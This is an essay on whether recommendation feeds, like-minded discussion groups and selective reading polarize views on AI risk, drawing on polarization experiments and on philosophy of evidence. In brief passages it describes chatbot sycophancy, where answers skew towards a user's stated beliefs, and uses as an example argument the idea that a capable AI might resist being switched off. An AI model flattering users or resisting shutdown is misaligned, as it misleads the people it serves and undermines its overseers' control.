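*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable polarizing effect from slanted video recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The experiments tested the accusation that YouTube leads viewers step by step towards more extreme videos. The researchers built a video site that looked like YouTube and altered real recommendations so that some people were offered more partisan videos than others. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, and then answered questions about their views.

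This is good evidence against the idea that an evening of bad recommendations can radicalise an ordinary viewer, but weak evidence about habits that last for years. Raemon, for example, took about four years to accept the case for AI risk. Liu, Baum and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. A smaller effect might build up with repetition or wear off by the next morning.

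### Why switching on X's feed changed opinions

The Facebook experiments took something away from people who had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching people to a ranked feed. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

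| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

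The effects are in percentage points. All four in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't change which party they identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The last row helps explain why the two columns differ. X's ranking showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them. At the end of the study, a chronological feed would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts to people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking on than to people who had never switched. A user who turns ranking off still has the list of followed accounts that ranking helped to build. Most participants in the Facebook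 experiments were probably in that position, so the lack of any effect there doesn't show that ranking had never influenced them.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of users might be different kinds of people. X ranked posts by default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the contrast, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. The studies also covered different platforms and years. The choice of questions probably explains less, because Nyhan and colleagues also asked about political issues and found no effect.

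X's ranking increased the conservative share of the political content that both groups saw, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This wasn't a filter bubble in the usual sense, which would have given Democrats less conservative content, and it made their political reading slightly more mixed. The ranking of activists' posts was closer to a filter bubble, since it favoured activists from the user's own side more strongly. The ranked feed also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from activists of any kind. If X treated AI in the same way, both Judith and Owen would see more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations.

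The kind of post a feed removes may matter as much as the number. The Decoder reports that in the summer of 2024, a different team filtered posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility out of the feeds of 1,256 American X users, and found that this affected how they felt about the other party. Nyhan and colleagues had demoted everything from like-minded sources, most of which was harmless. For AI risk, a filter that hid posts calling people "doomers" or "accelerationists" might reduce hostility more than one that hid half of a reader's favourite authors, but it might not introduce the reader to any new arguments.

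### When a chatbot gives one answer

None of these experiments tested a chatbot, and chatbots select information differently. Google shows users a page of links to choose from, including the ones they pass over, which is why Robertson and colleagues could compare exposure with engagement. A chatbot combines many texts into one answer, so it does most of the choosing for its users, who see only the material it includes.

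Users do some of that choosing through the questions they ask. Suppose Judith asks how AI could cause human extinction, and Owen asks why people exaggerate the danger. A good chatbot could give each of them three accurate, independent considerations. If each of Judith's has a likelihood ratio of 2, each of Owen's has a ratio of ½, and both start from 10% again, a single answer moves Judith to 47% and Owen to 1.4%, just as their reading did. The chatbot would have done nothing wrong, but they would have made the mistake of treating the answer to a one-sided question as a summary of the debate.

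A chatbot can also skew its answers towards the user's stated beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If Judith mentions that she has taken a course on AI safety and is worried, she may get a more alarming reply to a neutral question. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations, so this may happen even if she doesn't mention it again.

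A user can test for the two effects separately. To check for sycophancy, Owen could ask "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" in several new conversations, with the memory feature turned off. In half of them he would introduce himself as a worried student, and in the other half as a sceptical engineer. Because answers vary between attempts anyway, he should look for a difference between the two sets that is larger than the differences within each. To check the effect of wording, he would leave out the introductions and reword the question. Either result would apply only to that chatbot at that time, because companies update their models often.

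One advantage of chatbots over feeds is that users can usually get the other side's argument by asking. Owen can get the best case for worrying about AI within a minute. But he has to want it, and participants in the Google study engaged with more partisan news than their searches had offered them.

### From American politics to AI risk

All the experiments above are about American politics, so they bear on AI risk only by analogy. The basic mechanism should carry over, because a model that predicts clicks works the same way whatever the posts are about. People also keep following accounts they discovered by chance, whether they post about immigration or AI.

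The size of the effect is harder to carry over to views on AI risk. Neil Malhotra, who helped lead the chronological-feed experiment, suspects that opinions didn't move because political views are so entrenched. "Attitudes are very sticky," he says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years has a firmer view than someone who first heard about AI extinction last month. On X, opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not. A feed might therefore influence a newcomer's p(doom) more than their vote, and have little effect on Judith's or Owen's p(doom).

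AI risk is also a smaller subject than national politics, so one prolific account could supply most of what a user sees about it. Facebook's estimates of who is like-minded would be of little use here, because people who vote the same way can easily disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

Researchers could audit a video site to test directly whether its recommendations narrow what people see about AI risk. They would open new accounts, have half of them watch an interview with Yampolskiy and the other half a talk by LeCun, and record the recommendations that followed. They would also need to know what share of all the site's videos about AI risk was alarming. If it was 80%, a list of recommendations that was 80% alarming would reflect what people had made rather than a bias in the ranking.

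Money can change what content is available before any algorithm ranks it. Suppose an organisation that opposes AI regulation, or one that supports it, pays five popular science presenters to make videos from the same briefing. Their followers would see the videos even on a chronological feed. Because each presenter has a different style, the five would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

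If all five videos repeat one argument with a likelihood ratio of 2, a viewer who starts at 10% should move to 18% after the first video and stay there. A viewer who counts each video as a new consideration will reach 78%. A "sponsored" label on one video won't prevent this error unless it names the sponsor and the viewer notices the same name on the others.

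## Do like-minded groups push their members towards more extreme views?

Judith discussed her course readings every week with people who had read the same texts, and Owen talks about AI mostly with other engineers. Conversations like these can lead to group polarization, in which a group moves further in the direction it already leaned, rather than splitting into two camps. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) called this a "striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

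*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the best-known demonstration, which took place in Colorado in 2005. The researchers recruited 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, while the gap between the cities grew.

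In a later paper on the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade and colleagues (2010) report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the participants were not just agreeing out loud to be polite. But 63 people is a small sample, and every group was like-minded, so the experiment can't show how the same people's views would have changed in mixed groups.

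### New arguments or social comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. The first is social comparison. People want to hold the views their group admires, and a discussion shows them where the others stand. Suppose Owen tells his colleagues at lunch that he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and two people he respects say 1% and 0.1%. He may say 1% the next time, although nobody has given him a reason. (He might also treat their numbers as evidence, and people disagree about how much such evidence is worth.)

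The second explanation is that members learn new arguments from each other. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments that members know favour that side, but they don't all know the same ones. When they talk, each member therefore hears new arguments that nearly all favour the same side. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, held that this alone can explain polarization. They were replying to Sanders and Baron, who thought that social comparison also played a part: it gave members a motive to shift, and the arguments made the shift easier.

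Suppose three people on Judith's course would each put the risk at 10% if they knew no arguments. Each then learns one argument for worrying, independent of the other two.

| Member | Argument | Likelihood ratio | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Competing companies will cut corners on safety tests | 1.5 | 14% | 50% |
| Ben | Someone could use AI to make a virus | 2 | 18% | 50% |
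| Chloe | A capable AI might resist being switched off | 3 | 25% | 50% |

After the discussion, all three know all three arguments. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Their average estimate has risen from 19% to 50% and they no longer disagree, the same pattern as in Colorado. Nobody gave in to pressure or made an arithmetic error. Three engineers with equally strong sceptical arguments would start with estimates between 3.6% and 6.9% and all finish at 1.2%.

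The shift depends on the arguments being new to someone. If Anna, Ben and Chloe had all known only the argument about viruses, talking would have left them at 18%. The shift also depends on nobody in the group knowing the arguments on the other side. If there are three equally strong arguments against the risk that none of them has heard, someone who knew all six would still be at 10%. The discussion has then moved each member further from that figure, even though each is better informed.

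*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* points out that most experiments can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that a group with a clear majority will become more extreme. Their predictions differ when a group contains two camps of similar size. If social comparison is responsible, the camps should harden and move further apart, but if new arguments are responsible, they should learn from each other and move closer together.

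Repetition may also contribute. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies that support the hypothesis that people's attitudes become more extreme when they state them repeatedly. If Judith leaves a meeting more worried but can't name an argument that was new to her, repetition or comparison is a more likely cause than learning.

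### What changed in Dallas

Discussion doesn't always make people more extreme. The political scientist James Fishkin organises deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue using balanced information. One of these, "America in One Room", brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 844 voters who answered the same questions but stayed at home.

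The organisers tried to block both mechanisms above. To balance the arguments, they gave participants the strongest case for and against each of 47 policy proposals, and experts with opposing views checked the text. The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend and questioned panels of competing experts. Moderators raised arguments from both sides and kept their own opinions to themselves. To reduce social pressure, the organisers held no votes, and participants gave their final views in confidential questionnaires.

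Before the event, Democrats and Republicans were far apart on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). By the end, the parties' averages had moved closer on 22 of these. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the 22 changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The voters who stayed at home barely changed. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

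These four proposals show how different the movements behind those totals could be:

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
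| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties can shrink even when one party becomes more extreme. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees and came to oppose it more strongly. Republicans already disliked the bond for newborns and liked it even less afterwards. By the definition used for Colorado, both groups polarized, and the gap shrank only because the other party moved further in the same direction. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly, though not significantly.

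This pattern is consistent with people changing their views when they hear good arguments that are new to them, whichever side those arguments support. It could also come from a subtle slant in the briefings or the moderating, though more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

People who began at 0 or 10 couldn't move any further out, so some movement inwards was to be expected. They moved inwards on all 26 proposals, and moved significantly more than people in the comparison group who had started at the same extremes. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* reports significant depolarization on all 26 proposals, which is true of these people but not of the parties as a whole.

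Dallas differed from Colorado in too many ways to tell which difference mattered: in Dallas, the groups were mixed, the reading was balanced, moderators were present and experts answered questions. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a one-sided information diet just by reading a balanced summary.

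An experiment in Finland came closer to isolating the effect of like-minded company. Researchers sorted people by their views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. The experiment had 207 participants, and a trained facilitator led each group (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, *Talking with like-minded people*). Participants with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when everyone in their group shared those attitudes (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015, *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*). Like-minded groups don't always polarize, so the way people run a discussion seems to matter as well as who takes part.

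A recent laboratory experiment points the same way. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, in like-minded or mixed groups. Deliberation consistently moved the amounts towards benchmarks of fairness. But deciding how much to give away is a different task from estimating a probability, and most people probably find it easier to agree on what is fair than on what AI will do.

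It is less clear how long such changes last. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants in America in One Room eventually went back to their old views. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that some effects faded, but they report large differences in voting intentions between participants and the comparison group more than a year later. The effects of a weekend of balanced discussion may not last long once participants return to ordinary conversation.

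An AI safety course resembles both experiments. Most of the people who sign up probably lean the same way, as in Colorado, and someone leads the discussion, as in Dallas. But on BlueDot Impact's course, the discussion leader is an AI safety expert, whose own view the participants can easily guess.

### Can polarization be rational?

A group that has become more extreme has not necessarily reasoned badly. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the Finnish experiment, participants whose views became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking skills or emotional profile from those whose views moderated. In the example of Anna, Ben and Chloe, too, all three responded correctly to the arguments they heard.

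Group members would be harder to defend if they had known in advance which way the discussion would move them. In standard Bayesian theory, a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. If Owen expects that a month of reading the other side will, on average, raise his estimate from 1% to 5%, it should be 5% already. Yet people can often predict how their surroundings will change their views. A student leaving for a liberal university, for example, can expect to become more liberal.

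In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that such predictable shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it. In his main example, a word puzzle, Haley sees a string of letters with gaps and has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. The string was chosen by a fair coin toss, so that a word fits if the coin landed heads and none does if it landed tails. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

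If Haley finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads, and if she doesn't, the standard calculation puts heads at one in three. Dorst thinks this calculation leaves out the fact that a string with a solution may look faintly like a word even to someone who can't find it. He thinks Haley should respond to that impression, although she can't be certain she has read it correctly, so he gives her a higher estimate when she misses a real word.

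| What happens | How often | Standard estimate of heads | Dorst's estimate of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word fits and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| A word fits and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| No word fits | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst's version is more accurate in the second row and equally accurate in the others, so Haley has reason to prefer it. But her confidence in heads starts at 50% and would finish at 58% on average. Someone whose puzzles have solutions only when the coin lands tails should drift the other way. When Dorst ran the experiment, people in Haley's position finished at an average of 57.7%, and people in the opposite position finished at 36.3%. The two groups separated less when they drew marbles from urns instead, where the evidence could be weak but its meaning was clear. The experiment shows that people drift, but it can't show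 whether they should, which depends on Dorst's argument.

Searching a study for flaws is like searching a set of letters for a word. Suppose Owen has an hour and two new reports, one claiming that AI agents seek power and one claiming that they don't. He is better at finding flaws in the first kind because he has spent years rebutting such claims. If he finds a flaw, he knows how to adjust his view. If he doesn't, the report may be sound or he may have missed something, so he adjusts his view only a little. He will probably learn more from the alarming report, so he spends the hour on it. After a hundred such choices, he is more sceptical of AI risk than when he began. The same process makes Judith, who is good at finding flaws in reassuring reports, more worried.

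Dorst builds on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who also thinks it reasonable to look harder at surprising evidence. But Kelly holds that readers who know they have done so must allow for it. If Owen searched only the alarming reports for mistakes, he should expect to have found mistakes only in those. Dorst thinks ambiguity still makes readers' views drift somewhat, even when they know they have looked harder at some evidence. He also extends the idea to groups, arguing that a speaker can predictably persuade listeners by making the evidence for one side easier to interpret than the evidence for the other.

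*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity disappears once Haley describes her evidence properly. She can ask how often a string seems word-like to her when there is a word and when there isn't, then apply the standard rule to that impression, which returns her expected estimate to 50%. The post accepts that real people's views will drift, because they can't keep track of every possible observation, but it regards the drift as a sign of flawed reasoning rather than a kind of rationality.

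A commenter on the post turned the objection into a bet. Before the puzzle, a trader buys two tickets from Haley. The first pays $1 on heads and costs 50 cents, her starting price. The second pays $1 on tails and is handed over after the puzzle. Its price is what Haley expects it to be worth to her by then, which is about 42 cents on Dorst's figures. One of the tickets must pay, so the trader is certain to get $1 for about 92 cents. Haley could refuse to sell the second ticket in advance at that price, since she still gives tails a 50% chance. If she sells it only after the puzzle, at the price her new estimate implies, the trader still gains about 8 cents a round on average but can lose money in some rounds. When no word fits, for example, the two tickets cost $1.17. Dorst's defence is that no fixed set of bets can guarantee Haley a loss. That can be true even if she loses on average to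 someone who always trades at her latest price.

For a reader of arguments about AI, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Both expect selective scrutiny to move people predictably, and Dorst concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they scrutinised both sides of a question evenly. His argument gives Judith a reason not to call Owen or herself irrational, but it doesn't make either of their estimates more reliable. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, confirmation bias also comes partly from effects that are reasonable at each step, but it compounds over complex thinking because it enters at several stages.

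### An audience at Harvard

The experiments so far concern politics or puzzles. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides the closest evidence on AI risk. It reports a Harvard survey of the audience at an event in March 2026, who arrived with much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers had given. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

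About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across anonymous surveys taken before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

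| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and moved up.)

People who knew less tended to move more, as the persuasive-arguments theory would predict, since newcomers heard more arguments that were new to them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Of the ten experts, two moved down and none moved up, which could easily be chance. People also rated their own familiarity, and only after the event, so someone whose view had just changed might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand.

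The audience chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of them completed both surveys. This self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people, though it doesn't explain why the same people gave different answers an hour later. People willing to spend an evening with Soares may be unusually open to his case. Under Trammell's drop-out model, many people who found the first steps of that case unconvincing would have stayed at home.

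The Harvard survey also had no control group. In Dallas, the voters who stayed at home showed that opinions were not shifting anyway. At Harvard, some people may have changed their answer because they were considering the question a second time, or because they could tell which answer the evening favoured. A control group could have answered the same survey before and after a talk on another subject.

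The two people on stage also wrote the paper. Soares had written the book, argued for it and then helped to measure how well he had persuaded people. Anonymous answers and openly stated limitations reduce the concern, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat the survey, ideally with a sceptical speaker as well.

Even a perfect version of this survey would measure persuasion more than group polarization. The audience mostly listened rather than exchanging arguments or learning each other's estimates, so neither mechanism had much chance to work between members. They also did not clearly lean one way on the main question, where their average was almost exactly 50%. They did strongly favour making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people agreed with this to some degree and 73% agreed strongly. Afterwards, 96% agreed and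 85% agreed strongly. The group moved further in the direction it already favoured, but one speaker could have caused that without any discussion.

Researchers could test for group polarization directly by recruiting people with known estimates of AI risk and randomly assigning them to concerned, sceptical or mixed groups. Some groups would exchange only their estimates, some only arguments, and a control group would exchange neither. If estimates rose in the concerned groups that shared only estimates, new arguments could not be the cause.

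## Is learning that your reading was selected a reason to change your mind?

Whatever such an experiment found, Judith already knows that her course, her friends and her discussion group helped to form her view of AI risk. That might lead her to this argument:

1. I put the risk at nearly 50% because of the company I kept.
2. If I had kept different company, I would have put it at about 1%.
3. So I should be less confident in my estimate.

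Owen can make the same argument with the two figures swapped.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had this worry about his own work. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

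In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like Cohen's should change a person's mind. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The definition leaves open whether the influence did any harm.

Judith can't easily check her premises. She can't go back and spend six years on Owen's team to see what she would think now, and Hyvärinen took a similar course without reaching a settled view. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

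### Why a different past is not enough

Almost everything people believe depends on the people around them. Judith believes that germs cause disease because her parents and teachers told her so, and if she had grown up in 1700 she would have believed something else. That by itself gives her no reason to doubt that germs cause disease. If it did, she would have the same reason to doubt nearly all of her beliefs.

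Causing a belief is different from justifying it, but the same thing can do both. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of a man who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that it has a boy's name. The memory causes his belief and also justifies it. In the same way, the course may have caused Judith's belief by giving her good arguments. Someone who tells her "you only think that because you took a safety course" is assuming that the course influenced her in some other way.

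The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, holding that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore the plainest evidence of their mistakes. If she learned that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt the belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

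Her main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming evidence that they do, and buys a puppy for her grandmother, who hates animals. The experimenters then email her that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues meant to make the data look convincing, and that everyone who saw the cues was convinced. They won't tell her which video she saw.

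The woman can't reasonably argue that because pets do help and she believes they do, she must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video. Vavova puts the chance that she saw the cues at about 50%, and it could be higher. If only half of the people who saw the ordinary video found the data convincing, two-thirds of all the convinced participants saw the cues. The experimenter, like anyone, might also be under some hidden influence, but she has no particular reason to think so and can keep her beliefs.

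Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it is mistaken. "Independent" means they must set aside the belief and the arguments and evidence for it. Judith therefore can't defend her course by saying that it taught her the truth about AI.

White doubted that any principle of this kind could avoid general scepticism. If people need independent proof that their thinking is reliable, they will never get it, because they would have to think to find it. Vavova's weaker principle applies only when someone has a positive reason to suspect an error, so the bare possibility that Judith is a brain in a vat doesn't trigger it.

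White also suspected that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement, since what should trouble Cohen is that clever people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova answers that a distorting influence can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, someone who found out would not be reassured by the lack of dissent.

Judith's argument therefore needs another premise: that the process that formed her view would probably have led her to it whether or not it was true. Suppose 90% of the students on a chemistry course leave believing that water contains hydrogen. If water contained none, experiments would have revealed this, the course would teach something else, and perhaps 1% would believe it. A student's belief is then 90 times more probable if it is true. Now suppose 60% of the students on an AI course leave worried if the danger is real,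 and 55% leave worried if it isn't. The ratio is 1.09, so the fact that a student came out worried says almost nothing about AI. Both students might have believed otherwise if they had spent the term elsewhere, but only the second has a problem. (Nobody knows these percentages for any real course, and they leave aside the strength of the arguments, as Vavova's test requires.)

On Vavova's account, Cohen probably did have a problem. Both before and after studying at Oxford, he thought that Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well. If there is a correct view of the analytic/synthetic distinction, one of the two schools was producing philosophers who were wrong about it, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

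Some philosophers would say that Cohen need not worry, because the same evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable conclusion. One person may care most about a theory's simplicity and another about how much it explains. Vavova accepts that this may be so, but people can also fail by their own standards, and learning about an influence can be evidence that they have. If Judith thinks that nobody should settle a hard question before hearing the best objections, and she settled this one after hearing objections for only an hour, she settled it too soon by her own standard.

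### Arguments a reader knows about but has not read

Cohen and his Harvard contemporaries had access to the same arguments, but Judith and Owen have read different ones and know it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examined this situation in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) and later in a book, *Knowing Our Limits*. Unpossessed evidence is relevant evidence that the person considering a question doesn't have.

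Suppose Owen finds several hundred forum posts about whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off. He reads none of them, but he can see from the titles that many answer objections he has made. On Ballantyne's view, he now has a reason to be less sure of himself, because the posts very likely include a defeater for his view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Knowing Our Limits*, people who aren't serious experts should expect to find counterevidence they couldn't answer, and should lower their confidence unless they have a special reason not to. One such reason is knowing that the source is unreliable, as with research on nicotine addiction funded by tobacco companies.

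The unread forum posts matter because competent people have read arguments like these and come away worried, not because there are so many posts. Owen has also read almost none of the research on how continents move, and he has no reason to think it contains a refutation of what he learned at school. The AI Impacts survey suggests that the people worried about AI aren't a fringe. Owen may think they are wrong, but he can't leave their arguments unread as he could those of people who believe the Earth is flat.

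Ballantyne also argues that people should worry if they haven't read a fair sample of the evidence. He calls a sample fair if every possible sample of the same size was equally likely to be drawn. Nobody's reading meets this standard, and probably nobody's should. Seven posts picked at random from a forum would probably be mediocre, and Owen would learn more from the best seven that people on both sides could recommend.

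A fair sample can also be unbalanced. In the earlier example, ten considerations pointed each way, and Judith and Owen each read seven that split five to two. If they had drawn their seven at random, the split would still have been at least that uneven 35% of the time. But Judith has no assurance that her split came from chance, and her organisers' purpose gives her a fair idea of which kind of consideration she is missing.

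Philosophers disagree about whether evidence a person has never heard of can undermine what they know or are justified in believing. In an example Gilbert Harman published in 1973, a woman reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She doesn't know that everyone around her has since heard false denials on television. Harman thought she doesn't know about the assassination, although her belief is true. Goldberg says in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that some philosophers have used Harman's examples to argue that unseen evidence can also make a belief unjustified, which Harman himself would have rejected. Owen's case doesn't depend on who is right. He has seen the list of posts, so his evidence already includes the fact that that literature exists and that competent people take it seriously.

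### "I would have heard about it by now"

Owen might naturally reply that if someone had a really good argument that AI could kill everyone, he would surely have come across it in six years as a machine-learning engineer. He hasn't, so there probably isn't one. Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). Ballantyne considers a version of it in *Knowing Our Limits*, in which a person would probably have heard of a successful objection if the evidence they lack included one, so not having heard of one gives them some reason to think there isn't one.

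People reason this way all the time, often correctly. If the president had resigned this morning, Owen would know by lunchtime. But the inference depends on what Goldberg calls coverage. Someone has to be looking for that kind of news and reporting it reliably, the report has to reach the person relying on the silence, and enough time has to have passed. A president's resignation meets all these conditions. A good argument about AI risk might have been on a forum for ten years without reaching Owen, because his colleagues don't read that forum and the subject never comes up at work.

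Not having heard a strong argument is better evidence that none exists if your sources would probably have mentioned one. Suppose Owen starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a strong argument exists. If he would have had a 90% chance of hearing about it, not hearing about it lowers that probability to 9%. If he would have had only a 20% chance, the probability falls to 44%.

Judith's coverage looks better, because people in AI safety discuss the subject constantly and some of them would be delighted to learn that the danger isn't real. If someone had published a short, decisive refutation, she would probably have heard of it. But if Trammell's drop-out model is right, she may have heard of it only from people who found it weak.

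Coverage is also better for events than for arguments. A reader who hasn't heard that a president resigned can conclude that it hasn't happened. With a long argument, Owen might have heard a summary that left out the crucial step, and wrongly think he had heard the argument.

### Reasons to stay put

Some philosophers defend people who hear about an unanswered argument and don't change their minds. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that a person can know that a counterargument is misleading even if every step seems right and they can't find the flaw. For example, the ancient philosopher Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because each time the fast runner reaches where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on. Someone who can't find the flaw in this still knows that runners overtake each other. *What's so bad about echo chambers?*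 quotes a later work in which Fantl adds that people who become more sensitive to counterarguments also become easier to mislead.

Fantl's defence works when the person has knowledge to protect. People have seen runners overtake each other, and that evidence doesn't depend on any reasoning Zeno disputes. Nobody has seen what happens after a society builds machines more capable than itself. Judith, at nearly 50%, doesn't claim to know whether there will be a catastrophe. Owen comes closer to claiming to know, but his confidence rests on arguments about what such machines would do, which the unread posts dispute. He could still use Fantl's defence against a narrower claim. If a post argued that a system he repaired last week was plotting against him, and he had found the faulty line of code, he could dismiss the post without answering every paragraph.

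In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), Endre Begby argues that people who stay in echo chambers needn't be doing anything wrong as individuals, even if the result is bad for society. Where misinformation is common and nobody can check everything, keeping to trusted sources may be a person's best protection. Evidential pre-emption, which means telling people in advance what the other side will say, can also work on a reasonable person. If Judith's friends have told her that engineers will call the danger of AI exaggerated, she learns nothing new when an engineer does.

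Begby's account may show that Judith did nothing wrong in trusting her friends, but she has since learned how her readings were chosen, and she needs to respond to that new evidence. Her friends' warning, if she treats it carefully, prepares her only for the fact that engineers disagree. Unless her friends also told her the engineers' reasons, a specific argument about why viruses are hard to make can still surprise her, and she hasn't yet taken it into account.

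Begby's defence is also available to everyone. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* describes two people, one who accepts climate change and one who denies it. Each reads only sources they agree with, talks mostly to allies and distrusts the other side's outlets. If trusting one's own circle were enough to justify a belief, both would be justified in keeping theirs.

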